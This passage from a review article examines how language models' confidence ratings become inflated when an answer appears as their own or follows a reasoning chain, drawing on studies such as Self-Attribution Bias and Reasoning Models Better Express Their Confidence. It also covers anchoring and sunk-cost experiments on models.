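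The table shows how many percentage points higher the ratings were in the assistant turn. The questions come from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects.

| Model | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
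| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average of the six | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

All the differences are positive, and those for the six open models are all statistically significant. These results answer the main objection to the latitude experiment, because here the model judges whether an answer is correct instead of writing it a second time.

The size of the effect varies too much for any single correction to work. The abstract's figure of up to 26% higher confidence is roughly the average for the verbal scale, where Qwen3 30B reaches 46 points. The same model's difference on P(True) is only 7 points, while Gemma 3 4B has its largest difference on P(True). Bigger models don't reliably show a smaller effect. From the small to the large version, the effect on stated percentages shrinks in Llama but grows in Qwen and Gemma.

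Llama 3.1 70B also shows why inflation and overconfidence need separate measurements. Its stated percentages had an ECE of 0.41, which changed by only 0.02 when the answer moved from one turn to the other, so most of its overconfidence must have another source.

The ratings were too high in both positions. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a well-calibrated model's ratings of them should add up to 100%. The actual totals ranged from 198% to 315% in the assistant turn and from 135% to 243% in the user turn, depending on the method.

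The model would not have chosen three of the four options, so the inflation of their ratings shows that placing an answer in the assistant turn can raise its rating even when the model didn't choose it. A plot of the individual ratings shows the largest shifts among wrong answers that the model rated near zero in the user turn and as high as 60% in the assistant turn. A model's preferred answer often starts with a high rating and has less room to rise, so ordinary self-ratings may be inflated less.

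Questions without listed options are closer to normal use. On an open-ended version of MMLU, the average difference was 7.5 points for P(True), 16.5 for stated percentages and 19.6 for the verbal scale, each lower than with listed options. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the averages were 19.5, 10.1 and 13.5 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they ranged from 8.0 to 10.9. A model's result on one set is a poor predictor of its result on another. For example, Qwen3 30B had a difference of 46 points on the verbal scale for MMLU but 1.1 on the maths problems.

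Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that these results count against sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, because a sycophantic model should rate the user's answer higher. But the prompt is a weak test of sycophancy because it presents a question "with answer" without indicating that the user believes the answer.

### The same reply, a later turn or a fresh context

A developer is more likely to choose when to ask for a rating than whose message the answer appears in. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of asking, using code that can be checked by running it.

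The experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. The experimenters kept only reports that an older 70-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to fix, so that mistakes would be common. A model received a report with the relevant files and wrote a patch. The experimenters asked for a rating in three ways. In the first, the model rated the patch in the same reply, on a scale from 1 (completely incorrect) to 10 (should pass every test). In the second, they placed the patch in the conversation as the model's earlier message and requested the rating in a new user turn. In the third, they started a fresh context and pasted the patch into the user turn as a proposed solution. The project's own tests then determined whether the patch worked.

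| When the model rated its patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In the same reply | 0.89 |
| In a later turn | 0.92 |
| In a fresh context | 0.99 |

In a fresh context, the model misranked about 1 in 100 pairs of one working and one failing patch, compared with 8 in 100 in a later turn and 11 in 100 in the same reply. Relative to rating in the same reply, waiting for a later turn eliminated less than a third as many errors as using a fresh context.

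A drop in AUROC matters more here than a rise in the average rating would, because a developer could correct a uniform rise by subtracting it. These ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so the two groups moved closer together, and subtracting a constant won't separate them again.

The exact figures deserve some caution. An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for a model that reads a patch without running it, and the experimenters chose bug reports on which failure was likely, so the gap may be smaller on other code. The paper is also inconsistent about which model produced the figures. The caption of the relevant plot says that GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated them for comparison, but the main text says that Claude Sonnet 4 was the rater in both cases.

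Khullar and colleagues tested whether the prompt format itself made ratings worse by having models rate each other's patches in the same formats. A worse format should lower the quality of ratings for anyone's code, but AUROC stayed at 0.99 when the rater had not written the patch, even when the patch appeared as its own message. Across the models they tested, inflation was largest when the rater was also the author. A developer who tests a rating prompt on a fixed set of patches from other sources may therefore miss a problem that appears when the model rates its own work.

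Multiple-choice questions allow a finer measurement. In their procedure, the model rates every option from 0 to 10, chooses one and then rates them all again. In one version the chosen option is described as the model's choice in the same reply, in another the second ratings come in a later turn that refers back to the choice, and in the neutral version nothing marks the option as the model's own. The informative quantity is

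selective rise = rise in the chosen option − average rise in the others.

Suppose the chosen option's rating goes from 6 to 8 and the others go up by 1 each. One point of the 2-point rise is general, because the rejected options also gained a point, and the other is specific to the chosen option. The neutral version shows how much of that second point comes from merely choosing and thinking again.

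Khullar and colleagues used 1,200 questions from MMLU and 1,000 synthetic questions with no right answer, so that knowledge could not justify favouring any option. Models raised their ratings of the option they had chosen, but the effect was weaker than with code and less consistent across models. Across the question-answering tasks, smaller models and models with public weights tended to shift their ratings most. The researchers expected a weak effect because the models were not rating text they had generated. In the multiple-choice task, the models chose among options that someone else had written.

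### How models describe what they chose

All the measurements so far concern whether an answer is right. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied a looser kind of favouritism that doesn't need a right answer. One model chose between two job candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits. A second model call received the candidates and the decision and commented on the neutral traits. GPT-4o scored each comment from −5 (unfavourable) to +5 (favourable). The experimenters assigned the traits at random in each of 50 rounds per model, so neither candidate was better on average.

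All 19 models described the neutral traits of the rejected candidate unfavourably, and most described those of the chosen candidate favourably or neutrally. The same happened with choices about health care, public policy and personal life. The 284 people who did the task scored 2.11 for their chosen candidate and −2.17 for the other, a wider gap than many of the models had.

The effect appeared to be stronger when the prompt told the model that it had made the choice itself. When the prompt said that a candidate "was chosen", the scores were 2.30 for the chosen candidate and −1.6 for the rejected one, a gap of 3.9. When it said "was chosen by you", the scores were 3.50 and −2.3, a gap of 5.8. The gap was therefore about two thirds as large when the prompt didn't say who had chosen.

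It is hard to tell whether the extra third is real. The significance tests compare chosen with rejected candidates under each wording, but they don't compare the two wordings. The paper also gives a standard error of 2.09 for the score of 2.30, and with an error that large, a rise of 1.2 points could easily be due to chance. If the figure is instead a standard deviation over 50 rounds, as its size suggests, the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

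Zhuang and colleagues also repeated Henkel and Mather's memory experiment with 17 models. The models were better at assigning good features to the options they had chosen than to those they had rejected, even though the full descriptions were still in the conversation. Smaller models tended to show more bias, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias.

These results are only indirect evidence about self-rating. Describing a job candidate favourably is not the same as estimating that the choice was correct, and a request to comment on a decision someone has already made may seem like a request to justify it. Still, the results suggest that a model asked to explain its answer before rating it will tend to describe the evidence in the answer's favour.

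### The conflict over authorship

Kumaran and colleagues removed the effect by telling the model that another model had written the answer. Khullar and colleagues found that such statements hardly mattered. They showed the rater insecure patches in a fresh context and told it that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. The average risk ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale.

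However, the two experiments changed the wording in different places. An answer can count as the model's own because it appears in the assistant turn, because the prompt says the model wrote it, or because the model did write it.

| Study | Position of the answer | What the experimenters varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Assistant turn | Stated author | Effect on switching disappears when the prompt names another model |
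| Khullar and colleagues, wording | User turn | Stated author | Ratings differ by about half a point in ten or less |
| Khullar and colleagues, cross-model | Assistant turn | Real author | AUROC is 0.99 for another model's code and about 0.9 for the rater's own |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Assistant or user turn | Position, with matching wording | Ratings 16 to 27 points higher in the assistant turn |
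| Zhuang and colleagues | Evaluator's prompt | "Was chosen" or "was chosen by you" | Gap grows from 3.9 to 5.8 |

In the latitude experiment, the second message denied that the model had written the answer, although the answer apparently remained in the assistant turn. In the code experiment, the prompt claimed that the model had written a patch, but the patch was in the user turn. Both results would follow if ratings are inflated only when the answer looks like the model's own message and nothing in the prompt denies that it is. A denial would then remove the effect, and claiming that the model wrote an answer in the user turn would not create it. This is only a guess, since the experiments also used different models and outcomes, and the result from Zhuang and colleagues fits it badly if the words "by you" do strengthen the bias.

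A second disagreement is harder to explain. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found large inflation for options that the models would never have picked, when those options were placed in the assistant turn. Khullar and colleagues found little inflation for patches that another model had written, even though these were also placed there. The length of the answer may be responsible. The only clue to who wrote the letter B is its position, but the style of a patch many lines long could reveal another author. The words "your answer" in the multiple-choice prompts may also have contributed to the inflation. Inflation doesn't always depend on real authorship, however, because Khullar and colleagues did see it for other authors' text in some settings outside code correctness.

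None of the four studies varied position, stated author and real author independently. Doing so takes eight versions of each prompt, all with the same question, answer and rating instruction. Until someone runs that experiment, it is safest for developers to assume that any of the three can raise a rating.

These experiments also provide little evidence about long reasoning, which puts far more of the model's own text before the rating. Kumaran and colleagues asked for a single letter, and their second prompt contained only the answer, even for o1-preview. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also used single letters in their main test. The patches that Khullar and colleagues collected are longer, but the later prompts left out any hidden reasoning behind them.

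## Measuring what the reasoning chain adds

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions directly, gets 60 right and rates its answers 66% on average. It then answers the same questions after writing out its reasoning, gets 72 right and rates its answers 90% on average. Accuracy rose by 12 points and the average rating by 24, so half of the rise in ratings is matched by better accuracy and the other half is inflation.

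Inflation is also the change in overconfidence, which here rises from 6 points without a chain to 18 with one. This helps when a paper reports overconfidence at each reasoning budget (the maximum number of tokens a model may spend on its chain) but not the ratings and accuracy used to calculate it.

The averages don't show which questions the rise came from. Suppose the model got 55 questions right both with and without reasoning, 23 wrong both ways, 17 right only with reasoning and 5 right only without it. Useful reasoning should raise ratings mostly for the 17 answers it corrected. If ratings rise just as much for the 23 answers that stayed wrong, the model has become more accurate but no better at recognising its mistakes.

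With 17 questions gained and 5 lost, the 12-point rise in accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so the inflation could be from 3 to 21 points. With 1,000 questions in the same proportions, the margin would be about 3 points.

### Token probabilities with and without a chain

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models on more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, using two prompts. They told the models to reply with only a letter in one prompt, and to think through at least three steps before giving the letter in the other. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter.

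Confidence rose with reasoning in all seven models. Accuracy rose too, but that can't explain the whole increase in confidence, because confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. For history and moral disputes, reasoning barely changed accuracy and often lowered it, while confidence in wrong answers still rose considerably.

Confidence may rise more for wrong answers partly because right answers often start near 100% and have little room to rise. The two sets of wrong answers also contain different questions, because reasoning corrects some mistakes and introduces others. Fu and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions where a model chose the same option both times, which keeps accuracy constant. The table shows the calibration error (ECE).

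| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, with chain | Same answer, direct | Same answer, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

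When the answer stayed the same, the error rose for every model. Across all questions, it fell for the two OpenAI models, probably because their gains in accuracy outweighed the inflation. Someone who looked only at GPT-4o's overall figures would conclude that reasoning had improved its calibration and miss the inflation.

Part of the rise may come from the prompt rather than the reasoning chain, because the two prompts contain different instructions and worked examples. Kim and Kang found that the wording of an instruction can greatly change the probability of an unchanged answer.

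In one example from Fu and colleagues, the model was asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. The right answer was bradycardia, a slow heartbeat. The model's chain wrongly described all four options as symptoms, so it gave no reason to choose bradycardia. The model chose it anyway, and its confidence was about 10 points higher than when it gave the same answer directly. In another example, a coherent but mistaken chain led to a wrong answer with a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. The probabilities may therefore still contain some information about accuracy, but in a narrow range near the top of the scale.

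### How a chain settles on an answer

Welch and colleagues attribute this rise to implicit answer conditioning, in which the chain determines the answer before the model states it. The first sentences favour one answer, later ones tend to support it, and by the end any other answer would contradict the text just before it.

A reasoning chain can raise a model's confidence without making it more accurate. Suppose a model without reasoning gives "2 inches" and "3 inches" a probability of 50% each. Its reasoning is useless, so half of its chains end in 2 and half in 3, and after each chain the model gives the answer it reached a probability of 95%. Accuracy is still 50%, but confidence has risen by 45 points. If the model wrote ten separate chains, the more common answer would typically appear in only about six of them, which would show uncertainty that isn't visible in a single chain.

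Welch and colleagues tested four models on four sets of questions about images. They measured confidence both as the probability of the answer's tokens and as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one. In their results, reasoning worsened the calibration of the token probabilities in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but improved the calibration of the agreement measure in all 16.

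To follow the rise in confidence, they cut chains off at successive points and measured the probability of the model's eventual answer. On MathVista, a set of maths questions about images, this probability rose at almost the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong, whereas useful reasoning should raise the probability of right answers faster. The rise alone would prove little, since an answer that a chain leads to will usually have gained probability along the way.

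They also counted how often the final answer appeared in the chain. Answers that appeared more often had higher token probabilities across all the models and tests, even among wrong answers. On its own, this correlation is weak evidence, because a model that favoured an answer from the start might both mention it more often and give it a higher probability.

Removing the mentions is a better test. For questions where the chain contained the answer, the experimenters blanked out every mention and remeasured the probability of the same final answer. As a control, they blanked out the same number of random tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL 8B on MathVista and on OK-VQA, whose questions require general knowledge as well as the image. The score measures how well the probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

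| Text before the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full chain | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Chain with the answer blanked out | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Chain with random tokens blanked out | 0.210 | −0.032 |

Blanking out the answer recovered 94% of the loss on OK-VQA but only 21% on MathVista. The maths chains may determine the answer without stating it, as "6 × 2" determines 12. Blanking out random tokens also made the maths ranking worse, so damage to the calculation probably offset some of the benefit of removing the answer.

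Longer chains went with lower confidence, even after the researchers controlled for whether the answer was right, so chain length doesn't explain the inflation. Better reasoning doesn't prevent it either. The version of Qwen3-VL 8B trained to reason scored 80.3% on MathVista, compared with 63.6% for the ordinary version, but its ranking score was 0.011 rather than 0.432, which means its token probabilities were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

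Welch and colleagues found no systematic inflation when they asked the models whether an answer was correct, but the prompt contained only the question, the image and the answer. In the reasoning condition, the model wrote a new chain about its confidence without seeing the one that had led to the answer. The result therefore doesn't show how the original chain would affect such a rating.

Accuracy also influenced these yes-or-no ratings. Reasoning improved their calibration for all four models on MathVista and on a set of expert-level exam questions, where accuracy mostly rose or stayed about the same. It worsened calibration for all four on OK-VQA, where it also made every model less accurate.

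### Phrases that go with high confidence

If the text of a chain raises confidence, particular phrases might be responsible. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for such phrases in the chains of nine models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They added the words "So, the answer is" to each chain and recorded the probability of the chosen option. They then used regression to predict this probability from how often each phrase of one to five words appeared in the chain.

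Phrases such as "final answer" often accompanied higher confidence, while "perhaps" and "mistake" often accompanied lower confidence. But the same phrase could have opposite effects in different models. "Wait" and "hmm" accompanied higher confidence in a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which is surprising if these words express doubt.

To test whether the phrases caused overconfidence, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. Calibration error fell in seven of the nine models, and they conclude that the link is causal. But when they told the models to use the phrases, which should have increased the error, it fell in five models. Qwen3's error fell from 0.198 to 0.166 when it had to avoid the phrases and to 0.167 when it had to use them. Something else about the new instructions, perhaps just the longer prompt,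 probably changed the ratings.

The largest improvement is misleading. When the Llama model avoided the phrases, its calibration error dropped from 0.245 to 0.079, but its accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.1%, about what guessing would achieve. The study is reasonable evidence that wording and confidence are correlated, but it only weakly supports the claim that deleting a few phrases would remove the inflation.

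### Ratings that improve as the chain goes on

The best evidence that long reasoning helps comes from models' stated confidence. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains before answering, with ordinary models built on the same base. Each model reasoned about a question, then assessed its confidence and chose one of ten ranges, such as 0.9 to 1.0, with the chain still in its context.

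The reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration and discrimination in 33 of 36 comparisons. In the other three, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, one reasoning model had an ECE of 0.042 and its ordinary counterpart 0.129. Their accuracies were 72.7% and 71.8%, so greater accuracy can't explain the difference. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence ranges.

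The tables list identical figures in every column for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3. This looks like a copying error, and it puts in doubt six of the 36 comparisons behind the count of 33.

Yoon and colleagues tested the chain's effect within each model, because training changes more than the length of a model's reasoning, so comparing different models can't isolate that effect. They cut each chain off after every tenth of its length and asked for an answer and a rating. As more of the chain became visible, calibration mostly improved steadily in the reasoning models, but in the ordinary models it showed no consistent trend and sometimes became worse. On one of the two tests, the ordinary models' Brier scores were best before any reasoning.

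They then edited the chains of one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked it to answer and rate its answer again. GPT-4.1 removed the phrases that expressed doubt in one edit, and every passage that considered an alternative or reversed an earlier step in the other. Both edits also left out the model's reasoning about its own confidence, so they should be compared with the third row below. NonambigQA contains factual questions with only one interpretation.

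| Chain shown to the model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |
| Full | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No reasoning about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 | 49.4% | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Also no phrases of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.784 |
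| Also no alternatives or backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |

Removing the reasoning about confidence made little difference, so most of the benefit came from reasoning about the question. Without phrases of doubt, the model became more overconfident but ranked its answers better, because it mostly used two ratings, 95% for answers that were usually right and 65% for answers that were usually wrong.

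Removing alternatives and backtracking had the largest effect on calibration. If nearly all the calibration error is overconfidence, the change in ECE approximates the change in the gap between rating and accuracy. By that estimate, the full chain reduced the gap by 11 points on TriviaQA and 16 on NonambigQA, compared with no chain. The one-sided chain raised it by 1 point on TriviaQA and lowered it by 2 on NonambigQA, so it left overconfidence close to its level without reasoning.

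The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of alternatives from the effect of length, because the edited chains were also shorter and the researchers report no control that removed the same amount of other text. A further experiment supports the same conclusion, though. Ordinary models became better calibrated when given three examples of a reasoning model's chains to imitate. For GLM-4, ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while accuracy rose by less than 2 points.

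### Stopping too early

A model that writes a short chain may become confident because it stops looking for more answers. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* with problems that have many solutions, such as finding every timetable without a clash, or every set of given numbers that adds up to a target. The model listed its solutions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers compared that rating with recall, the share of all valid solutions that the model had found.

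They compared ordinary models prompted to think step by step with reasoning models from the same three families. With short chains, ECE on the timetables was above 78 points in every family. Long chains reduced it by at least 18 points and brought it below 10 for OpenAI's o4-mini, but it stayed above 56 for the two open models. As the problems got harder, the long-chain models became less confident, while the short-chain models remained about as confident even though they found a smaller share of the solutions.

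These errors are hard to compare with ordinary calibration errors. A model that finds two of twenty valid timetables has a recall of 10%, but it could reasonably be 95% confident that both work. With long chains, Qwen3 8B found only 21% of the number sets, but 86% of those it listed were valid. If it interpreted the request as asking whether its listed solutions were correct, high confidence would have been appropriate.

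Guan and colleagues propose that overconfidence arises when reasoning converges too early on a few lines of thought, which they call cognitive rigidity. They interrupted long chains after different numbers of reflection steps and found that recall was higher and confidence lower after more steps. Adding the sentence "Wait, there may be other solutions" after a short-chain answer also improved recall but reduced overconfidence only slightly.

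They looked for signs of rigidity inside Qwen3 8B by measuring how widely the model spread its attention over the preceding text. With long chains, attention was more spread out in the middle layers, as the hypothesis predicts, but less spread out in the deepest layers. They explain the reversal as the model settling on its answer after a wide search. That's plausible, but an explanation fitted to both patterns after the fact is hard to test, and they describe the support as preliminary.

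### Irrelevant context and the end of a chain

Irrelevant text can also change both the chain and the rating. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave reasoning models problems on their own, after long passages of Shakespeare, after an unrelated exchange, or together with another problem. The models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens when the prompt contained other material, and their accuracy mostly fell. On a set of olympiad maths problems, Qwen3.5-27B got 74.5% right when given the problems on their own and 67.8% after the Shakespeare text.

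Most of the missing reasoning was from the end of the chain, where the model checks its answer. After the Shakespeare text, Qwen3-32B's reasoning was 12% shorter before the first candidate answer and 36% shorter after it.

The researchers removed the last 64 tokens of each chain and asked Qwen3-32B how confident it was in its partial solution. They kept the chain the same and changed only the irrelevant text around it. The table shows how often the model gave its highest rating.

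| Context during the rating | Chain written without extra text | Chain written after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 62.0% | 41.2% |
| 128 tokens of extra text | 68.0% | 48.2% |
| 16,000 tokens of extra text | 90.4% | 85.4% |
| An earlier, unrelated exchange | 78.4% | 64.4% |

Shakespeare's plays are no evidence about a maths problem, so the rise from 62.0% to 90.4% is unjustified. The shorter chains the model wrote after the Shakespeare text didn't cause the rise, since in every context it gave them its highest rating less often than it gave it to its ordinary chains. The irrelevant text appears to have made the model check less and, separately, made it more confident in whatever reasoning it had.

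A model may therefore rate the same chain higher late in a long conversation than in a short prompt. These figures show how often the model gave the highest rating, not its average rating, so they can't be used to estimate how many points of inflation to expect.

### Which difference explains the conflict

The studies that found inflation mostly measured token probabilities, while those that found an improvement measured stated confidence. The two groups also used different kinds of reasoning chains, so the effect of the rating method still needs to be separated from the effect of the kind of chain.

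| Rating | Chain from an ordinary model, or one-sided | Long chain from a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Same answers become worse calibrated (Fu and colleagues); ranking becomes worse (Welch and colleagues) | Ranking falls almost to chance on MathVista (Welch and colleagues) |
| Stated confidence | Little change or slightly worse (Yoon and colleagues) | Better calibration than with no chain (Yoon and colleagues) |

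The table suggests that the effect of a reasoning chain depends on both the confidence measure and the kind of chain. Token probabilities got worse with either kind of chain, while stated confidence improved only with long chains from reasoning models.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives some further support to the distinction between methods. When models gave no explicit reasoning, token probabilities always separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. In reasoning models with the chain in view, stated confidence did better in four of seven tests. The paper suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over the whole chain, so the final tokens' probabilities no longer capture it. A stated rating can reflect doubts expressed much earlier.

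But stated confidence can be inflated too, as it was in the ratings that rose with irrelevant text. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) also found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as its reasoning budget grew. Its overconfidence rose from 6 points with no budget to 21.3 with 384 tokens on statements from UN climate panel reports, and from 15.6 points with no budget to 35.6 with 320 tokens on statements about what causes cancer. By the calculation at the start of this section, these increases are 15 and 20 points of inflation.

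However, the model in that experiment was predicting how confident experts were in each statement, not rating its own answers. A chain that collects support for a statement could easily make the experts seem more certain than they were. The reported increases also occurred within the first few hundred tokens, although the budget went up to 24,576, so they are stronger evidence against short reasoning chains than against long ones.

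*Thinking Out Loud* found that longer chains went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1. Harder questions may account for both, so the correlation doesn't show that length itself lowers either. In smaller models, calibration error rose modestly once chains passed 10,000 tokens, perhaps because confidence didn't fall as fast as accuracy.

Experiments that force a model to reason for longer avoid the problem of hard questions and show no reliable benefit. Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to the end of finished chains to make models continue, and calibration didn't consistently improve. Khullar and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget didn't consistently reduce a model's bias towards its own work.

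The chain's content fits the results on stated confidence better than its length does. Chains that considered alternatives improved the ratings, and removing the alternatives eliminated most of the improvement but barely changed accuracy. This matches what Koriat and colleagues found when people wrote reasons against their own answers. It would also explain why forcing a longer chain often fails, because a model can continue after "Wait," by repeating its earlier argument.

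## Telling sunk cost, anchoring and self-consistency apart

Suppose the model in the clock example is 95% confident in its answer of 12 after a long chain of reasoning, but would be only 70% confident if it couldn't see that it had already answered. The visible 12 may cause the difference by acting as an anchor, or the long chain may cause it by acting like a sunk cost. Another possible explanation is self-consistency, where the model favours judgments that agree with what it has already said. Or the text before the rating may simply make "12" easy to predict, without any attachment to the answer.

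The explanations differ over what should change the rating when the evidence stays the same.

| Explanation | When the rating should rise | What should make no difference | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Any answer is on display | Who wrote the answer, and how much work went into it | No pull from an answer credited to someone else |
| Sunk cost | More effort has gone into the answer | How predictable the answer's wording is | Equal ratings after short and long chains, or a large rise for a one-letter answer |
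| Self-consistency | The model treats the answer as its own | How long the answer took | An equal rise for an answer credited to another model |
| Conditioning on text | The context makes the answer predictable | Who wrote the answer | Different ratings for two authors when the answer is equally predictable |

Splitting the rise into parts shows which comparison tests which explanation. Imagine that confidence in 12 is 70% when no earlier answer is visible, and 74% when the prompt shows 12 and a short chain as another model's work. It is 82% when the prompt shows the same text as the model's own, and 95% when the chain is much longer but adds no evidence. Then

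95 − 70 = (74 − 70) + (82 − 74) + (95 − 82) = 4 + 8 + 13.

Anchoring or conditioning on text could explain the 4 points that come from showing the answer at all. Self-consistency would explain the 8 points from ownership, and a sunk-cost effect would explain the 13 from length. In a real experiment, some of the 4 points might be justified, because another model's answer is a second opinion.

Anchoring can be distinguished from conditioning when the answer is a number. An anchor of 12 should pull the model's estimate towards 12, making 11 and 13 more likely too, whereas text that merely repeats "12" should raise only the probability of "12". This test doesn't work for multiple-choice letters, because B is not a quantity between A and C.

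### The pull of a displayed number

Models shift their estimates towards numbers in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions from a prediction game, such as what the temperature in Ottawa would be on a Sunday afternoon. They gave the models a relevant fact, in this case that it had been 68°F the Sunday before. Some prompts then added a low hint and others a high one. For the Ottawa question, the hints were predictions by two players, Tom's 60°F and Sally's 76°F.

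Each model answered each question 30 times under each hint. In 151 of 162 comparisons, the average answers differed in the same direction as the hints, although some differences were too small to be significant. On one question, the hints were 600 apart, and the average answers were 123 apart for GPT-4, 317 for GPT-4o and 399 for GPT-3.5. Asking the models to reason step by step, to reflect, or to ignore the hint did not reliably remove the effect.

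The experiment supports the prediction that an anchor works no matter who wrote it, because some of the anchors were forecasts from Tom and Sally, not from the model. But those forecasts might contain real information, and so might the other hints, such as a share's lowest price the previous week. A forecaster who ignored them all would not necessarily do better.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) used less informative anchors. They asked 20 models to act as managers and allocate a budget or another resource, choosing from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. One version of the prompt first included a question about whether the manager intended to allocate more than a program-generated percentage, such as 87%. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no effect, the average score was 0.39, and 19 of the 20 models had positive scores.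 The models could reason freely before choosing, but this did not eliminate the effect. A question about 87% could still suggest that 87% is a sensible amount to consider.

A number from a roulette wheel gives no good reason to change an estimate. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) adapted the wheel-of-fortune experiment for six small open models. The prompt said that the wheel had landed on 10 or 65, asked whether the percentage of certain countries in the United Nations was larger or smaller than that number, and then asked for an estimate. Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100% and took the probability-weighted average, rather than collecting written answers. The higher anchor usually raised this average, by amounts that varied greatly between models.

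Simple copying could produce the same result. If a model moved 10% of its probability onto whichever anchor it was given and changed nothing else, its average answer would be 0.1 × (65 − 10) = 5.5 points higher after 65 than after 10. To rule this out, an experimenter could exclude the anchor from the possible answers and check whether the remaining probabilities still shift towards it.

Valencia-Clavijo also removed parts of the prompt in every combination to measure how much the anchor number itself contributed to each answer's probability. A shift in the estimates did not always go with a larger contribution from the number. Valencia-Clavijo therefore treats the results as anchoring-like behaviour and doesn't claim that the models share the process that produces anchoring in people. For example, people may adjust too little from a starting value, and a model could produce similar estimates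 by reproducing patterns in text that people wrote.

None of these three experiments measured a self-rating, but they make it plausible that a confidence figure already in the text, such as "I'm 95% sure", would pull a later rating towards it. A low figure should then lower the rating, which would not follow from a general tendency to favour one's own answer. Anchoring is a poor explanation for most of the rise in confidence that a visible answer causes, however. In the latitude experiment, the visible answer stopped affecting switching when the prompt credited it to another model, whereas an anchor should still have had an effect.

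### Money already spent

The closest test of sunk costs in a model, *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), adapted Staw's investment role-play for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one condition, the model chose which of two company divisions should receive $10 million, then learned how that division had performed over the next five years. In the other, it played a new executive who inherited the decision. In both conditions, it then divided $20 million between the two divisions.

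| Performance of the funded division | Model made the first decision | Someone else made it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |
| Good | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |

After bad results, o4-mini gave about a quarter of the new money to the division that had received the first investment, and slightly less when it had made the original decision itself. Escalation would have meant giving more in that case. The prompts stayed close to a well-known experiment, so o4-mini may have recognised the task and the answer that counts as rational. The result is therefore better evidence about explicit decisions than about unnoticed bias.

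Barkett and colleagues then had the model advise a vice-president who had made the first investment. It never supported his plan to put more money into a failing division, but it also supported continuing with a successful one only 5.6% of the time. In the first experiment it had given most of the money to successful divisions, so the measure of support may be unreliable.

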